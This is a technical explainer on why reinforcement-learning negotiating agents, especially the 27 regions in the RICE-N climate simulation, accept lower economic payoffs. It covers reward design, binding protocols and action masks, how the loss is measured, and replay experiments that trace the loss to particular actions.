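# Why cooperating AI negotiators accept lower economic payoffs, and how to find the cause

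## What it means for a negotiating agent to accept less

Automated negotiation is the field of computer science that builds software agents that bargain with one another over prices, the division of a job, or the use of a shared resource. Programmers long wrote these agents by hand for one set of bargaining rules and had to rewrite them when the rules changed. Many researchers now train them by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored well.

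An agent that can negotiate should end up no worse off than one that cannot, because it can reject every offer. But some trained agents have ended up worse off. In one simulation of world climate talks, nearly every region earned less with negotiation than without it, and the researchers could not explain why. Several different faults produce this result, and they need different fixes.

### How agents learn from reward

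At each step, a learning agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is one complete run, such as a century of climate policy simulated in 20 steps of five years each. Over many training episodes, the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

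Most systems weight that sum by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step the agent must wait for it. At a discount factor of 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36% of its original value. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) insist in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the discount factor is part of the objective, not a setting to tune for better results. A negotiated deal often reduces reward now and increases it later, so an agent with a low discount factor may turn down a deal that its owner, who cares about the whole century, would have wanted.

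When several agents interact, each agent's payoff depends on what the others do. A best response is a policy that earns an agent the highest possible payoff while the others' policies stay fixed. If every agent's policy is a best response to all the others, the agents are in a Nash equilibrium, and none of them can gain by changing its policy alone. A Nash equilibrium can still be bad for every agent. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Albrecht and colleagues use, two agents get −1 each if both cooperate and −3 each if both defect, but each agent gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to defect. So low payoffs for every agent don't prove that any of them learned poorly.

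Agents usually learn alongside one another, in what researchers call self-play. This can mean that every agent runs the same learning algorithm but keeps its own policy, or that a single policy trains against copies of itself. In both cases, each agent's progress changes the problem the others face. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the common practice of treating other agents as part of the environment is correct when their policies are fixed, but not when all the agents are learning at once. Training may therefore stop at a set of policies that is not an equilibrium.

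### Three outcomes for two agents

Suppose two agents face three possible outcomes. The numbers below are payoffs, meaning the economic quantity that matters to an agent or its owner, such as money or consumption.

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Deal A | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Deal B | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Bargaining theory, which goes back to a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash, describes a situation like this using the set of payoffs the parties could agree on and the disagreement point, the payoffs they get if they agree on nothing. Here the disagreement point is (4, 4). Each agent's payoff at that point is its walk-away payoff, or disagreement payoff. A deal is individually rational if it gives every party at least its walk-away payoff, and it is a Pareto improvement on no deal if somebody gains and nobody loses. Deal A meets both conditions,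 but Deal B meets neither because agent 1 gets 3 and would have got 4 without a deal.

Deal B still does well by several standards. It has the largest total, which Albrecht and colleagues call welfare-optimal. It is also Pareto-optimal, since no other outcome makes one agent better off without making the other worse off. The textbook's simple measure of fairness, the product of the payoffs, also favors deal B, with 27 against 24 for deal A and 16 for no deal. None of these standards uses the disagreement point, so they don't show agent 1's loss. A researcher who reports only totals can miss it.

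Agent 2 gets 4 whether it accepts or refuses deal A, so it can't learn to accept from its own payoff, and the agents can fail to reach the deal even if neither makes a mistake. Agent 1 has no economic reason to sign deal B unless the rules let agent 2 hand over part of its 9.

Those rules, called the negotiation protocol, set who may propose what, how the others accept, and what an accepted proposal obliges the parties to do. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained self-interested agents under two protocols for much the same problem, in which agents must form a team strong enough for a task and split one unit of reward. Under the first protocol, an agent proposes a team and a division of the reward. The deal is binding if everyone it named accepts. If anyone declines, another round begins with a randomly chosen proposer.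 Under the second protocol, agents gather at a location and each posts the share it demands instead of making offers. The game ends once agents at the same location form a strong enough team and their demands add up to no more than one unit.

With more than two parties, "walking away" can mean that nobody reaches an agreement, which is how the term is used here, or that one agent stays out while the rest go ahead. An agent's payoff can differ greatly between the two cases, and either can be the better one for it. In the team-formation games, an agent left out of the winning team gets nothing. In climate talks, the agent that stays out may do best, because it benefits from the others' emissions cuts without making its own. Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, simulated this with four identical countries, whose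 scores are negative because they add up costs. When all four made the same fixed effort to cut emissions, each scored −21.78. When one reduced its effort, its score rose to −21.69 and the other three fell to −21.87. The gain is small, but a country that counts only its own costs is still better off reducing its effort.

### When the reward differs from the payoff

A training algorithm adjusts an agent to maximise a number called its reward. The designer decides whether that reward equals the agent's payoff, as we have assumed so far. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts the field by how agents' rewards relate. In cooperative settings, all agents share one reward. In competitive settings, one agent's gain is another's loss. In mixed-motive settings, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly clash. Most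 negotiation is mixed-motive.

A designer can also blend other agents' payoffs into an agent's reward. Write u_i for the payoff of agent i and R_i for its reward:

R_i = u_i + w × (sum of the others' payoffs)

Here w is the weight on others, meaning how much one unit of another agent's payoff counts relative to one unit of the agent's own. The reward is individual at w = 0, mixed between 0 and 1, and fully shared at w = 1, where every agent maximises the same total. Agents have a wholly or partly shared objective whenever w is above zero.

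*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea with a different parameter. Each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1. Dividing the formula by s does not change which policy is best, and it gives w = (1 − s) / (s(n − 1)), the weight on each other agent's reward relative to the agent's own. An agent that keeps everything has w = 0, and one that keeps exactly 1/n has w = 1. When there are many agents, w can be small even if an agent gives away much of its reward. Among 27 agents, for example, s = 1/2 gives w = 1/26.

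In the example, agent 1 with an individual reward scores 4 for no deal and 3 for deal B, so it should refuse B. With a fully shared reward, it scores 8 for no deal, 10 for deal A and 12 for deal B, so B becomes the best outcome even though agent 1's own payoff drops to 3. Agent 1 switches from refusing B to preferring it at some weight between these two cases. An agent that accepts B under such a reward is following the objective its designer gave it.

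A reward can also lead an agent to accept a lower payoff without making it care about the other agent. Suppose a designer wants agents to reach agreements and adds a bonus of 2 for closing any deal. Deal B's payoff of 3 now gives agent 1 a score of 5, against 4 for no deal, so agent 1 will sign B even though it gives agent 2's payoff no weight. A low payoff is therefore poor evidence of a cooperative motive.

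When agents share a reward, they can't tell from the reward alone whose action earned it. If one agent does something useful while another gets in the way, both receive the same signal. Du and colleagues describe this as a problem of credit assignment, the task of working out which of many decisions, by which agent, caused a given reward. They add that individual rewards are easier to learn from, but that games with individual rewards tend to have many poor equilibria.

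### The unexplained loss

The puzzle comes from *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation through AI* (Marjou, Braud and Fromentoux, 2023). The researchers used RICE-N, a simulation of the world economy and climate in which 27 regions, each a learning agent, negotiate over emission cuts. They trained the regions with and without the simulation's default negotiation protocol. Negotiation reduced warming but also lowered the regions' combined reward by about 8%. The losses persisted when the researchers altered population and technology growth for a high-ranked, a middle-ranked and a low-ranked region. They conclude that the root cause "remains to be identified".

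Cutting emissions takes money, so some economic loss is expected. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which presents RICE-N, likewise reports that two negotiation protocols slowed warming but caused a minor drop in production. The agents' acceptance of such a loss needs explaining because each region's reward depended on its own population and its own consumption, which makes w zero. Marjou and colleagues wrote of a cause "incentivizing agents" to lower their economic reward, but that wording assumes an incentive that their experiment did not establish.

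There are three possible explanations, and the two-agent example can illustrate each. In each case, agent 1 gets 3 when it could have had 4.

The protocol may have imposed the loss. Its rules may commit agent 1 to deal B regardless of what it would have chosen, or they may let it refuse but make refusing lead to a lower payoff. If the other side could punish a refusal by leaving agent 1 with only 2, accepting 3 would be a best response, and a perfectly trained, perfectly selfish agent would accept. It would still be worse off than without negotiation.

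An agent may also accept less because its reward favors doing so. With the shared objective and the bonus for closing deals, agent 1 could refuse but scores more by signing.

The remaining possibility is that the agent had not learned which action earns more reward. Agent 1 is allowed to refuse, and refusing would earn it more reward, yet it keeps accepting because training stopped too early, because it rarely tried refusing, or because it could not connect the acceptance with the loss. That connection can be hard to make when the loss comes later. In the simulation of Moll-Elsborg and colleagues, for example, proposing and accepting bring no immediate reward, and the consequences follow only once the countries choose their climate policies.

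All three explanations predict the same final payoff of 3, but they predict different results when a researcher intervenes. If the protocol imposed the loss, agents that act at random should suffer much the same loss. If the reward caused it, scoring each outcome with the reward formula should put deal B above no deal. If agent 1 had not learned to do better, retraining it while agent 2 stays fixed should bring its payoff back to 4. The causes can also combine. For example, a protocol that binds agents too easily does the most damage to agents that have not yet learned to refuse.

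### Why "accept" can mislead

In everyday speech, accepting an offer implies preferring it to the alternative. In a simulation, "accept" is an action whose consequences depend on the protocol. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues tested two kinds of agreement. In the non-binding kind, an agent can accept a commitment and then ignore it without penalty, so its acceptance reveals very little about what it prefers. In the other kind, an agent is penalized if it falls short of what it accepted, so accepting exposes it to a possible loss.

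The default protocol in RICE-N makes breaking an agreement impossible by using an action mask, which removes forbidden actions from an agent's options. Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023), who entered a competition built on the simulation, explain in their critique *AI4GCC* how the mask can produce ambitious climate policy even when the agents have learned nothing. Each region must honour the highest proposal it has accepted. With 27 regions exchanging proposals, at least one of those a region deals with is likely to require a large cut, which the mask then enforces.

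An agent can regularly accept less even if it answers offers at random. Suppose agent 2 offers deal B ten times in an episode, agent 1 tosses a coin to answer each offer, and a single yes is binding. Agent 1 avoids deal B only if all ten tosses come up no, which happens on average once in 1,024 episodes. In the log, agent 1 would accept a payoff of 3 in practically every episode, though it has no preference for deal B and has never compared 3 with 4.

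## Measuring the loss and who bears it

The first step in finding the cause is to measure how large the loss is and how it is divided among the agents. Both results depend on what researchers count as payoff and which outcome they compare it with. RICE-N is a useful case because several teams ran the same simulation but measured it differently, and a protocol that looks excellent by one measure can look disastrous by another.

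### What the regions do and what they earn

The 27 regions in RICE-N are fictitious. They differ in population, capital, technology and carbon intensity, which is the carbon a region emits per unit of output. At each of the 20 five-year steps, a region makes five kinds of choice:

- its savings rate, the share of output it invests
- its mitigation rate, the share of its emissions it pays to avoid
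- how much it wants to import from each other region
- how much it is willing to export
- the tariffs it puts on other regions' goods

If negotiation is on, the regions exchange and answer proposals before they make these choices.

A region's production depends on its technology, capital and population. Gross output is what remains of production after subtracting damage from global warming and the cost of the region's own mitigation. The region invests part of its gross output, exports part, and consumes the rest along with its imports. Investment adds to capital, so it lowers consumption now and raises production later. Mitigation also lowers consumption now, but its benefit goes to all regions.

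At each step, a region receives this reward:

reward = L × ((c/L + ε)^(1 − α) − 1) / (1 − α)

Here c is the region's consumption, L is its population, ε is a constant, and α sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes this as isoelastic utility. More consumption always raises the reward, but by less when people already consume a lot.

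The formula includes neither other regions' consumption nor the temperature, so warming affects a region's return only through the output it destroys. No region's actions can change population, so when a region's return falls between two experiments with the same population settings, the cause must be a change in its own consumption.

In RICE-N, the training algorithm scores each region's actions by that region's own consumption, though two features can give the impression of a shared objective. The software reports a "collective reward", which is the sum of the 27 regional returns, but no region trains on it. According to Rawat, the regions also share one neural network, with different inputs for each region, but this does not change how their actions are scored.

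Some climate simulations give every region the same reward. In *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas et al., 2025), that reward is based on global temperature and global economic output. In that simulation, unlike in RICE-N, the shared reward could explain why a region gives up some of its own output.

### How much the regions lost

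Marjou and colleagues trained the regions from scratch five times without negotiation and five times with it. Each run lasted 40,000 episodes, and they averaged the results over the last 100. The collective reward fell by about 8%, from 165.5 without negotiation to 152.9 with it, and warming over the century fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees.

An unlucky run can't explain the gap of 12.6, which is several times larger than the standard deviation across the five training runs, either without negotiation (0.5) or with it (3.4). But because results varied more with negotiation, a single run would be a poor guide to the size of the loss.

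The regions did not share the loss evenly. Here are ten of the 27, in order of what they earned without negotiation:

| Region | Reward without negotiation | Reward with negotiation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22.6 | 21.2 | −7% |
| 20 | 16.2 | 15.7 | −4% |
| 18 | 11.5 | 9.5 | −18% |
| 19 | 5.5 | 4.4 | −20% |
| 13 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.8 | −23% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 3.0 | −17% |
| 23 | 1.5 | 1.1 | −27% |
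| 7 | 1.1 | 0.9 | −19% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% |

No region gained, 25 lost, and regions 4 and 13 were unchanged to the precision given. Marjou and colleagues write that the losses ranged from 0 to 20%, but their regional figures show losses of 23% for region 3 and 27% for region 23. The collective reward under negotiation is also listed with those figures as 150.5 instead of 152.9, which would make the overall loss 9%. Both totals show an overall loss under negotiation.

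The collective figure mostly reflects the large regions, since the five highest earners account for nearly half of it. If each region counts equally, the average loss is 11%. Which region lost the most also depends on whether losses are measured in units of reward or as a share of each region's reward. Region 18 lost the most units, 2.0, which is five times as many as region 23, but region 23 lost a larger share.

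Marjou and colleagues also compared the regions' ranking with and without negotiation. No region moved more than two places, which they see as an advantage because it gives regions a reason to take part. But rank is a weak incentive. Region 9 rose two places and still lost 8% of its reward, and a region that cares only about its own consumption gains nothing from overtaking a neighbor that lost more.

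### Why some regions lost more than others

Part of the unevenness probably comes from applying similar commitments to different economies. *Dynamic Grouping for Climate Change Negotiation (2023)*, another paper on RICE-N, notes that the simulation's standard negotiation ended with the same 90% minimum mitigation rate for every region. A 90% cut costs far more in an economy that relies on coal than in one that already emits little.

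In *AI4GCC-Team – Below Sea Level*, a policy brief for the competition built on RICE-N, Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023) measured how unequal such costs can be. They used a different protocol, in which regions form clubs around a common mitigation rate, and ran it 40 times. A region's total mitigation cost was strongly correlated with its carbon intensity (0.94). Regions with better technology tended to pay less (−0.4), as did regions with more capital, though that correlation was weaker (−0.26).

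The losses that Marjou and colleagues found partly fit this picture. Region 3 starts with about four times the carbon intensity of region 4, and it lost 23% while region 4 lost nothing. Region 10 has an even lower carbon intensity than region 4 and still lost 17%, but its starting technology level is only about an eighth of region 4's. These comparisons cover only a few regions under a different protocol, so they can suggest an explanation but not confirm it.

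The percentages for single regions are also less certain than the total. In the runs with altered population and technology growth, which lasted 10,000 episodes, region 6 lost 5% on average, compared with 15% in the main experiment. Region 15 lost 4% instead of 7%, and region 19 lost 14% instead of 20%. The regional figures for the main experiment come without standard deviations, so a small loss, such as region 12's 2%, may be noise.

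### Higher output can mean lower payoffs

The competition scored negotiation protocols on an economic index, which measured gross output, and a climate index, which measured the rise in temperature. Neither measured consumption, on which the regions' reward depends. In *AI4GCC - Track 3: Consumption and the Challenges of Multi-Agent RL*, Jiralerspong and Gidel (2023) showed the effect this omission can have by comparing untrained regions, the same regions after 10,000 episodes of training, and an artificial case in which an action mask forced every region to invest and mitigate as much as possible. The first two cases had no negotiation.

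| | Untrained | Trained | Almost no consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 33,662 | 13,441 | 86,926 |
| Gross output | 6,704 | 5,364 | 8,665 |
| Warming (degrees) | 4.51 | 4.55 | 2.37 |
| Economic index | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Climate index | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Collective reward | 104.62 | 164.98 | 15.17 |

Training raised the agents' reward by 58% but lowered the economic index from 0.67 to 0.52. The regions learned to consume more and invest less, so they ended the century with less capital and lower output.

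The artificial case scores best on both indices, so a researcher who looked only at them would choose it. Its regions produce the most and warm the planet least, but they consume almost nothing, and their reward is 91% below that of the trained regions.

Some competition entries may have come close to the artificial case. Team Ravenclaw reported a protocol under which regions negotiated over both mitigation and savings. It produced warming of 2.39 degrees, output of 8,642 and an economic index of 0.89, nearly the same as the artificial case. Because output and warming were so close, the regions probably consumed very little, but confirming that would require the reward, which the team's results don't include.

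Renting and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by running the simulation with every combination of ten levels for each of the five actions, keeping the actions fixed and identical across regions. The 100,000 runs produced only 100 distinct pairs of index scores, because only savings and mitigation affected the indices. The highest reward came with a climate index of just 0.33 and an economic index of 0.6. They also found that the simulation's standard protocol scored better after one episode of training than after long training. To take advantage of this, they entered three protocols, each trained for a single episode, and described their entry as contrary to the spirit of the competition.

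Zhang and colleagues report a minor drop in production, but this doesn't show how much the regions' payoffs fell. Consumption can fall while production holds steady, if regions invest more or spend more on mitigation. They also report a fairer split of mitigation costs, but the lost consumption may not be split more fairly.

Jiralerspong and Gidel recommend adding a utility index or replacing the economic index with one. Utility is the right measure to start from when diagnosing a loss, because the agents were trained to raise it. Output and temperature are still worth reporting, but separately, because in a combined score a climate gain can hide an economic loss that the agents had no reason to accept.

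### What a percentage of reward means

The reward in RICE-N is utility, and a 27% fall in utility isn't a 27% fall in consumption. The formula subtracts 1 inside the brackets, which sets the zero point. Subtracting a different number would change every percentage in the regional table, but not what any region does, the direction of its loss, or the size of that loss in units of reward. The table therefore shows that region 23 lost reward, but a researcher would have to report consumption to show whether its people became 27% poorer.

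The measured loss also depends on how long the simulation runs. Renting and colleagues found that, with no mitigation, climate damage reduced output by only about 8.5% in the standard 100-year simulation, but by about 13% and 22% when they extended it to 200 and 300 years. The standard simulation therefore includes the cost of emission cuts but leaves out any benefits that arrive after year 100. An owner who also cares about the next century might judge the same policy a good investment, and part of the measured loss would then come from ending the simulation too early.

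### Choosing what to compare with

A loss is a difference between two outcomes, so the choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of measure. The fair comparison for trained negotiators is agents with the same training that do not negotiate. Comparing them with untrained agents can make a loss look like a gain. In the experiments above, negotiating regions earned 152.9. In Jiralerspong and Gidel, untrained regions earned 104.62 without negotiation, so negotiation would seem to have raised the reward by 46%. Trained regions earned 164.98 without negotiation, and compared with them, the negotiating regions earned 7% less.

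Mixing the two studies this way is possible only because their trained regions earned nearly the same reward without negotiation, 164.98 and 165.5. Reported temperatures without negotiation agree much less closely. Marjou and colleagues report 5.8 degrees of warming, Jiralerspong and Gidel 4.55, and Wozny and colleagues 4.43. A team that took its baseline from another team's paper could credit its protocol with more than a degree of cooling that negotiation did not cause. Each team should train its own baseline, with the same code and settings as its negotiating agents.

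One estimate of the walk-away payoff is what agents trained without negotiation earn. Another is what agents trained with negotiation earn when every proposal is automatically rejected. The two can differ because, if agreements bound the agents in almost every training episode, they had little practice at acting without one and may do badly when every proposal fails. If they do, their real alternative to a deal is worse than the first estimate, and accepting a poor deal may be the best they can do with the policies they have.

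Moll-Elsborg and colleagues used their fixed equal-effort policy as a cooperative benchmark for trained countries. With high climate damage and non-binding agreements, the trained countries together scored between −210.33 and −206.01, against −190.83 for equal effort. This shows that they missed a better outcome, but not that negotiation hurt them, because they might have done just as badly without it.

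### Measuring a loss in practice

A researcher who suspects that negotiation is lowering agents' payoffs should choose the payoff measure before looking at the results. It should be the quantity the agent's owner cares about, such as consumption, profit or hours saved, in its natural units. If the training reward differs from that quantity, the researcher should record both. If the payoff falls while the reward rises, that suggests the reward is the cause. If both fall, the reward is less informative, and the protocol or the training becomes more suspect.

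The next step is to train two groups that differ only in whether they can negotiate, and to repeat the training from several random seeds. Rawat notes that a learned solution in RICE-N isn't guaranteed to be optimal, and that another seed may produce a different one. Classical versions of the model don't have this problem because they compute an optimum directly. Five training runs per group were enough to establish the total loss in the experiment by Marjou and colleagues. Detecting a small loss for one region may take more runs, and the spread between runs should appear next to every regional figure.

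Measuring the agents after training also helps, because during training they still sometimes try actions at random. If a single random acceptance is binding, the loss recorded in training may be larger than the loss from the policy the agent would use afterward. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues avoid this by reporting "greedy" policies, in which each agent always takes the action it rates highest. Comparing the loss during training with the loss under greedy policies shows how much of it comes from random actions.

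Finally, the results should list every agent's score along with the total, because the total doesn't show how a loss is divided. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues give both, as ranges over three runs. With low climate damage, the best-placed country scored −12.38, slightly better than the −12.40 it would have had under equal effort, even though the total was lower, at about −50.1 against −49.6. Each country's share of the mitigation ranged from 1% to 59%, although the countries were identical.

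### Reading the pattern of gains and losses

The pattern across agents can rule out some explanations before anyone runs another experiment. Suppose an agent's payoff changes by d compared with no deal, and the payoffs of all the other agents together change by D. With a weight w on others, the agent's reward changes by

d + w × D

If the agent lost payoff, d is negative, and its reward can rise only if w × D is larger than the loss. When w is at most 1, D must then also be larger than the loss, so the total payoff must rise. A shared objective of this kind can therefore explain why an agent would prefer a losing deal to no deal only if the deal raised the group's total payoff.

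In the experiment by Marjou and colleagues, no region gained and most lost. D was negative for every region, so a positive weight on others would have made the outcome less attractive. The regional results alone would rule out concern for others as a sufficient explanation, even if we didn't know that w was zero. Regions that cared about one another could still have reached this outcome, but only if something else went wrong, such as rules that bound them to bad deals or training that failed to teach them better ones.

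Other patterns are harder to trace to one cause. In deal B from the earlier example, agent 1 loses and the total rises, which could result from either a shared objective or a protocol that holds agent 1 to a deal it accepted at random. For each pattern, the table below lists the cause to check first and another that can produce the same figures. It assumes that payoffs are averaged over several training runs and compared with the payoffs from no deal.

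| Who gains and who loses | Total payoff | Check first | Could also be |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent loses and the others gain more | Rises | A shared objective | A protocol that binds the loser to a deal it would refuse |
| One agent loses about as much as another gains | Stays about the same | Exploitation of an agent that has not learned to refuse | A protocol that lets the winner punish a refusal |
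| One agent gains and the others lose more | Falls | Free-riding on the others' efforts | Exploitation that wastes part of what it takes |
| Every agent loses | Falls | Binding rules or poor learning; concern for others cannot explain it by itself | A bonus for closing deals |

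## Tracing the loss to particular actions

A region in RICE-N controls only its savings, mitigation, desired imports, export limit and tariffs, so the 8% loss across all regions must come from changes in these actions that lower consumption. It helps to find out which changes matter before asking why the agents made them. Zhang and colleagues describe the standard protocol as enforcing agreements on mitigation alone, so a loss from savings would need a different explanation from a loss from mitigation.

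### How the regions' behavior changed

Marjou and colleagues averaged each action over the 27 regions, with and without negotiation. The ± values are standard deviations over five training runs.

| Action | Without negotiation | With negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation rate | 0.009 ± 0.005 | 0.041 ± 0.002 |
| Savings rate | 0.011 ± 0.002 | 0.059 ± 0.002 |
| Maximum exports | 1,727 ± 730 | 1 ± 3 |
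| Desired imports | 0.022 ± 0.001 | 0.024 ± 0.002 |
| Tariffs | 0.021 ± 0.001 | 0.022 ± 0.003 |

Mitigation and savings increased severalfold, and maximum exports fell almost to zero, which the researchers call surprising. Desired imports and tariffs hardly changed.

According to the paper's text, negotiation led to "lower saving rates", but the table shows a fivefold rise. Swapped columns can't explain this, because mitigation would then have fallen under negotiation even though the planet warmed less. Either "lower" is a mistake or the two savings figures are reversed. Data on the regions' capital would show which, since regions that save more build up more capital, but the paper doesn't report them.

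The scale of the table is also unclear. If 0.041 were the share of emissions avoided, a cut of about 4% would have reduced warming from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees, which isn't plausible. The figure of 1,727 can't be the export limit a region chooses, because that limit is a share between 0 and 1 in RICE-N. It may be a quantity of goods. The table therefore shows the direction of each change, but not its size.

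Without negotiation, maximum exports varied between runs by 730 around their average, while the collective reward varied by only 0.5 around 165.5. Within that range, the export limit seems to have made little difference to reward. This is plausible because what a region ships also depends on how much the others ask for. But a limit near zero would stop almost all trade.

### Why mitigation earns so little back

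In RICE-N, mitigation reduces a region's output at the step when the region mitigates and again at every later step. A region that has held the same mitigation rate for decades still pays the full cost of that rate, although improving technology gradually lowers that cost. Renting and colleagues criticize this feature of the model, arguing that much of the real cost is transitional, since a wind farm, for example, is expensive to build but not to keep running.

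In return, the region suffers less damage from warming. The best evidence of how much that is worth comes from a sweep of 100,000 fixed-action simulations by Renting and colleagues. Every region mitigated at the same rate, so each benefited from everyone's cuts and none could free-ride. Even so, the highest reward came with a climate index of 0.33, which is worse for the climate than the 0.43 that Jiralerspong and Gidel report for trained regions that did not negotiate.

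In RICE-N, regions seem to consume most over a century when all of them do little about the climate. This makes the loss under negotiation much easier to explain. Joint mitigation may cost the group more than it returns, unlike cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both agents gain if both cooperate. The sweep doesn't prove this for every policy, because each region held its rates constant and could choose from only ten levels. A policy that started with small cuts and raised them as technology improved might do better.

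The size of the climate damage supports the same conclusion. Without mitigation, warming reduces output by about 8.5% over the century, so preventing all of it would raise output by only about 9%. Renting and colleagues also trained regions without negotiation in their 200-year and 300-year simulations to see whether the heavier damage there would lead regions to mitigate more, but mitigation rates did not change.

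The researchers conclude that temperature has little effect on reward, but their results could have another explanation. Each region pays for its own cuts but receives only a fraction of the benefit, so a self-interested region might refuse to mitigate even if warming were very costly to it. Learning is also harder when the benefit arrives a century or two after the action. Repeating the sweep over 300 years would distinguish between these explanations, because all regions would again mitigate together and none would need to learn anything.

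Researchers can also count later damage without lengthening the simulation. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues add 15 years of projected climate damage to the final reward, so that their countries have a reason to consider what happens after the simulation ends.

Climate damage can't explain the loss under negotiation, because warming was lower and the regions lost less output to it. The changes in their actions must therefore have cost them more than the net loss of 8%.

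### Savings reduce consumption now and raise it later

The effect of savings is less obvious. *Dynamic Grouping for Climate Change Negotiation* sets out how a region's consumption of its own goods depends on its savings rate s and its gross output Q:

domestic consumption = (1 − s) × Q − exports

A higher savings rate plainly lowers consumption in the same step. The paper goes further and argues that savings have only negative effects on reward in RICE-N. But the model also has an equation for capital, which Marjou and colleagues reproduce:

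next step's capital = what is left of current capital + 5 × s × Q

The 5 is the number of years in a step. The savings rate and the time left determine whether the extra output later makes up for the consumption given up now. Savings in the last step are a pure loss, because the simulation ends before the new capital produces anything.

Trained regions learn to save fairly little, as the drop in capital in Jiralerspong and Gidel's experiments showed. If negotiating regions saved several times more than trained regions normally do, as the table suggests, the extra savings probably reduced their reward. If they saved less, according to the text, they may also have lost reward, because they would have had less capital later. A small departure from the best savings rate in either direction reduces reward only slightly, but a fivefold one could reduce it substantially.

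Jiralerspong and Gidel's artificial case forced maximum savings and maximum mitigation together, so it can't show how much of the fall in reward came from each.

### Why tariffs don't hurt their target

In many climate models, countries use tariffs to punish a country that refuses to cut emissions. Earlier models often subtract a fixed amount of welfare for each unit of tariff. RICE-N has no such rule, and its designers expected tariffs to hurt through their effect on trade.

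Renting and colleagues tested this with regions trained for 100,000 episodes without negotiation. In each run, they picked a region at random and put it in one of three conditions. All other regions charged a "pariah" the same fixed tariff, at level 5, 7 or 9 on the simulation's scale. A "free trade" region faced no tariffs, and a control region faced whatever tariffs the trained agents chose. The researchers ran each condition 1,000 times at each tariff level and adjusted the rewards for the large differences between regions. They found no significant difference in reward between the three conditions.

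They then fixed all actions at levels that allow a lot of trade, where tariffs should matter most. Tariffs still did not change the target's reward. The region that imposed them lost 0.02% to 6.50% of its own reward.

The cause is how the simulation accounts for traded goods. Suppose region A asks region B for 10 units and B ships them. B's domestic consumption falls by 10. If A charges a 50% tariff, B's consumption still falls by 10, but A consumes only 5 of the units it receives. Nobody gets the other 5, because the simulation calculates tariff revenue but never uses it. The tariff therefore reduces A's consumption without affecting B's.

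A region in this version of RICE-N therefore can't use tariffs to punish another for rejecting a deal, so fear of tariffs can't explain why regions accept deals that hurt them. The finding may not hold for later versions.

### Does losing trade hurt?

The fall in exports is the largest change in the table, and the evidence on its effect conflicts. Renting and colleagues fixed mitigation at 90%, savings at 30% and tariffs at zero, then varied how much regions wanted to import and were willing to export. Every region earned more when trade was limited. The size of the gain is less clear. They report that stopping trade raised rewards by "1-2322%" compared with maximum trade, depending on the region. The upper figure may be missing a decimal point, but it could also be correct, because even a modest improvement would be an enormous percentage gain for a region with a reward close to zero.

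The proposed explanation for the loss is the weight that RICE-N puts on home goods. When a region exports, it consumes less of its own goods, and its imports don't make up for the reduction.

Jiralerspong and Gidel take the opposite view, that some trade raises utility, though they don't test it. They base this on what economists call the Armington assumption, that goods from different countries are imperfect substitutes. RICE-N calculates a region's total consumption as

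(h × home goods^ρ + sum of f × each region's goods^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here h and f are the weights on home and foreign goods, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is between 0 and 1, the first few foreign goods are worth a lot and each additional one adds less.

A small example shows how both teams could be right. Suppose two regions have 100 units each and swap some of them, with ρ = 1/2, h = 0.8 and f = 0.2. Without trade, each region's total consumption is 64. It rises to 68 if they swap 6 units, but falls to about 20 if they swap the maximum of 90.

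The effect of losing exports therefore depends on how much the regions traded before they negotiated. If they traded about the right amount, ending trade added to their loss. If they traded too much, ending trade raised their reward and masked part of the loss from mitigation and savings.

### Resetting one action at a time

The experiments above change actions in artificial settings, often with every region doing the same thing. A more direct method is to start from the negotiated outcome and undo one change at a time.

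A researcher first records every action of every region at every step, once with negotiation and once without. Feeding the negotiated actions back into the simulation should reproduce the negotiated rewards. The researcher then replaces one type of action, such as savings, with the actions recorded without negotiation, and keeps the other four types as negotiated. The rise in reward is the amount of the loss recovered by resetting savings. The action mask has to be off during these replays, or it will push a reset mitigation rate back up to the agreed level.

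The experiment should replay recorded actions rather than let the trained agents choose new ones, because the agents respond to the state of the world. After a change in savings, they might also change their exports, and the result would mix the effect of savings with that of their reactions. Experiments with live agents are useful for measuring this combined effect.

Resetting all five actions should restore the full reward earned without negotiation. If it doesn't, the two recordings differ in something other than the actions, such as the population settings, and the comparison isn't valid.

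The researcher should also work in the other direction, starting without negotiation and introducing one negotiated action at a time. Suppose resetting savings raises reward by 5 units, but introducing negotiated savings alone lowers it by 8. The effect of savings then depends on the other actions, so single resets won't divide up the loss correctly. Running every combination solves this. Five actions, each either negotiated or reset, give 32 combinations. Five training runs with negotiation and five without can be paired in 25 ways, which makes 800 simulations. None requires training, and Renting and colleagues ran 125 times as many for their sweep.

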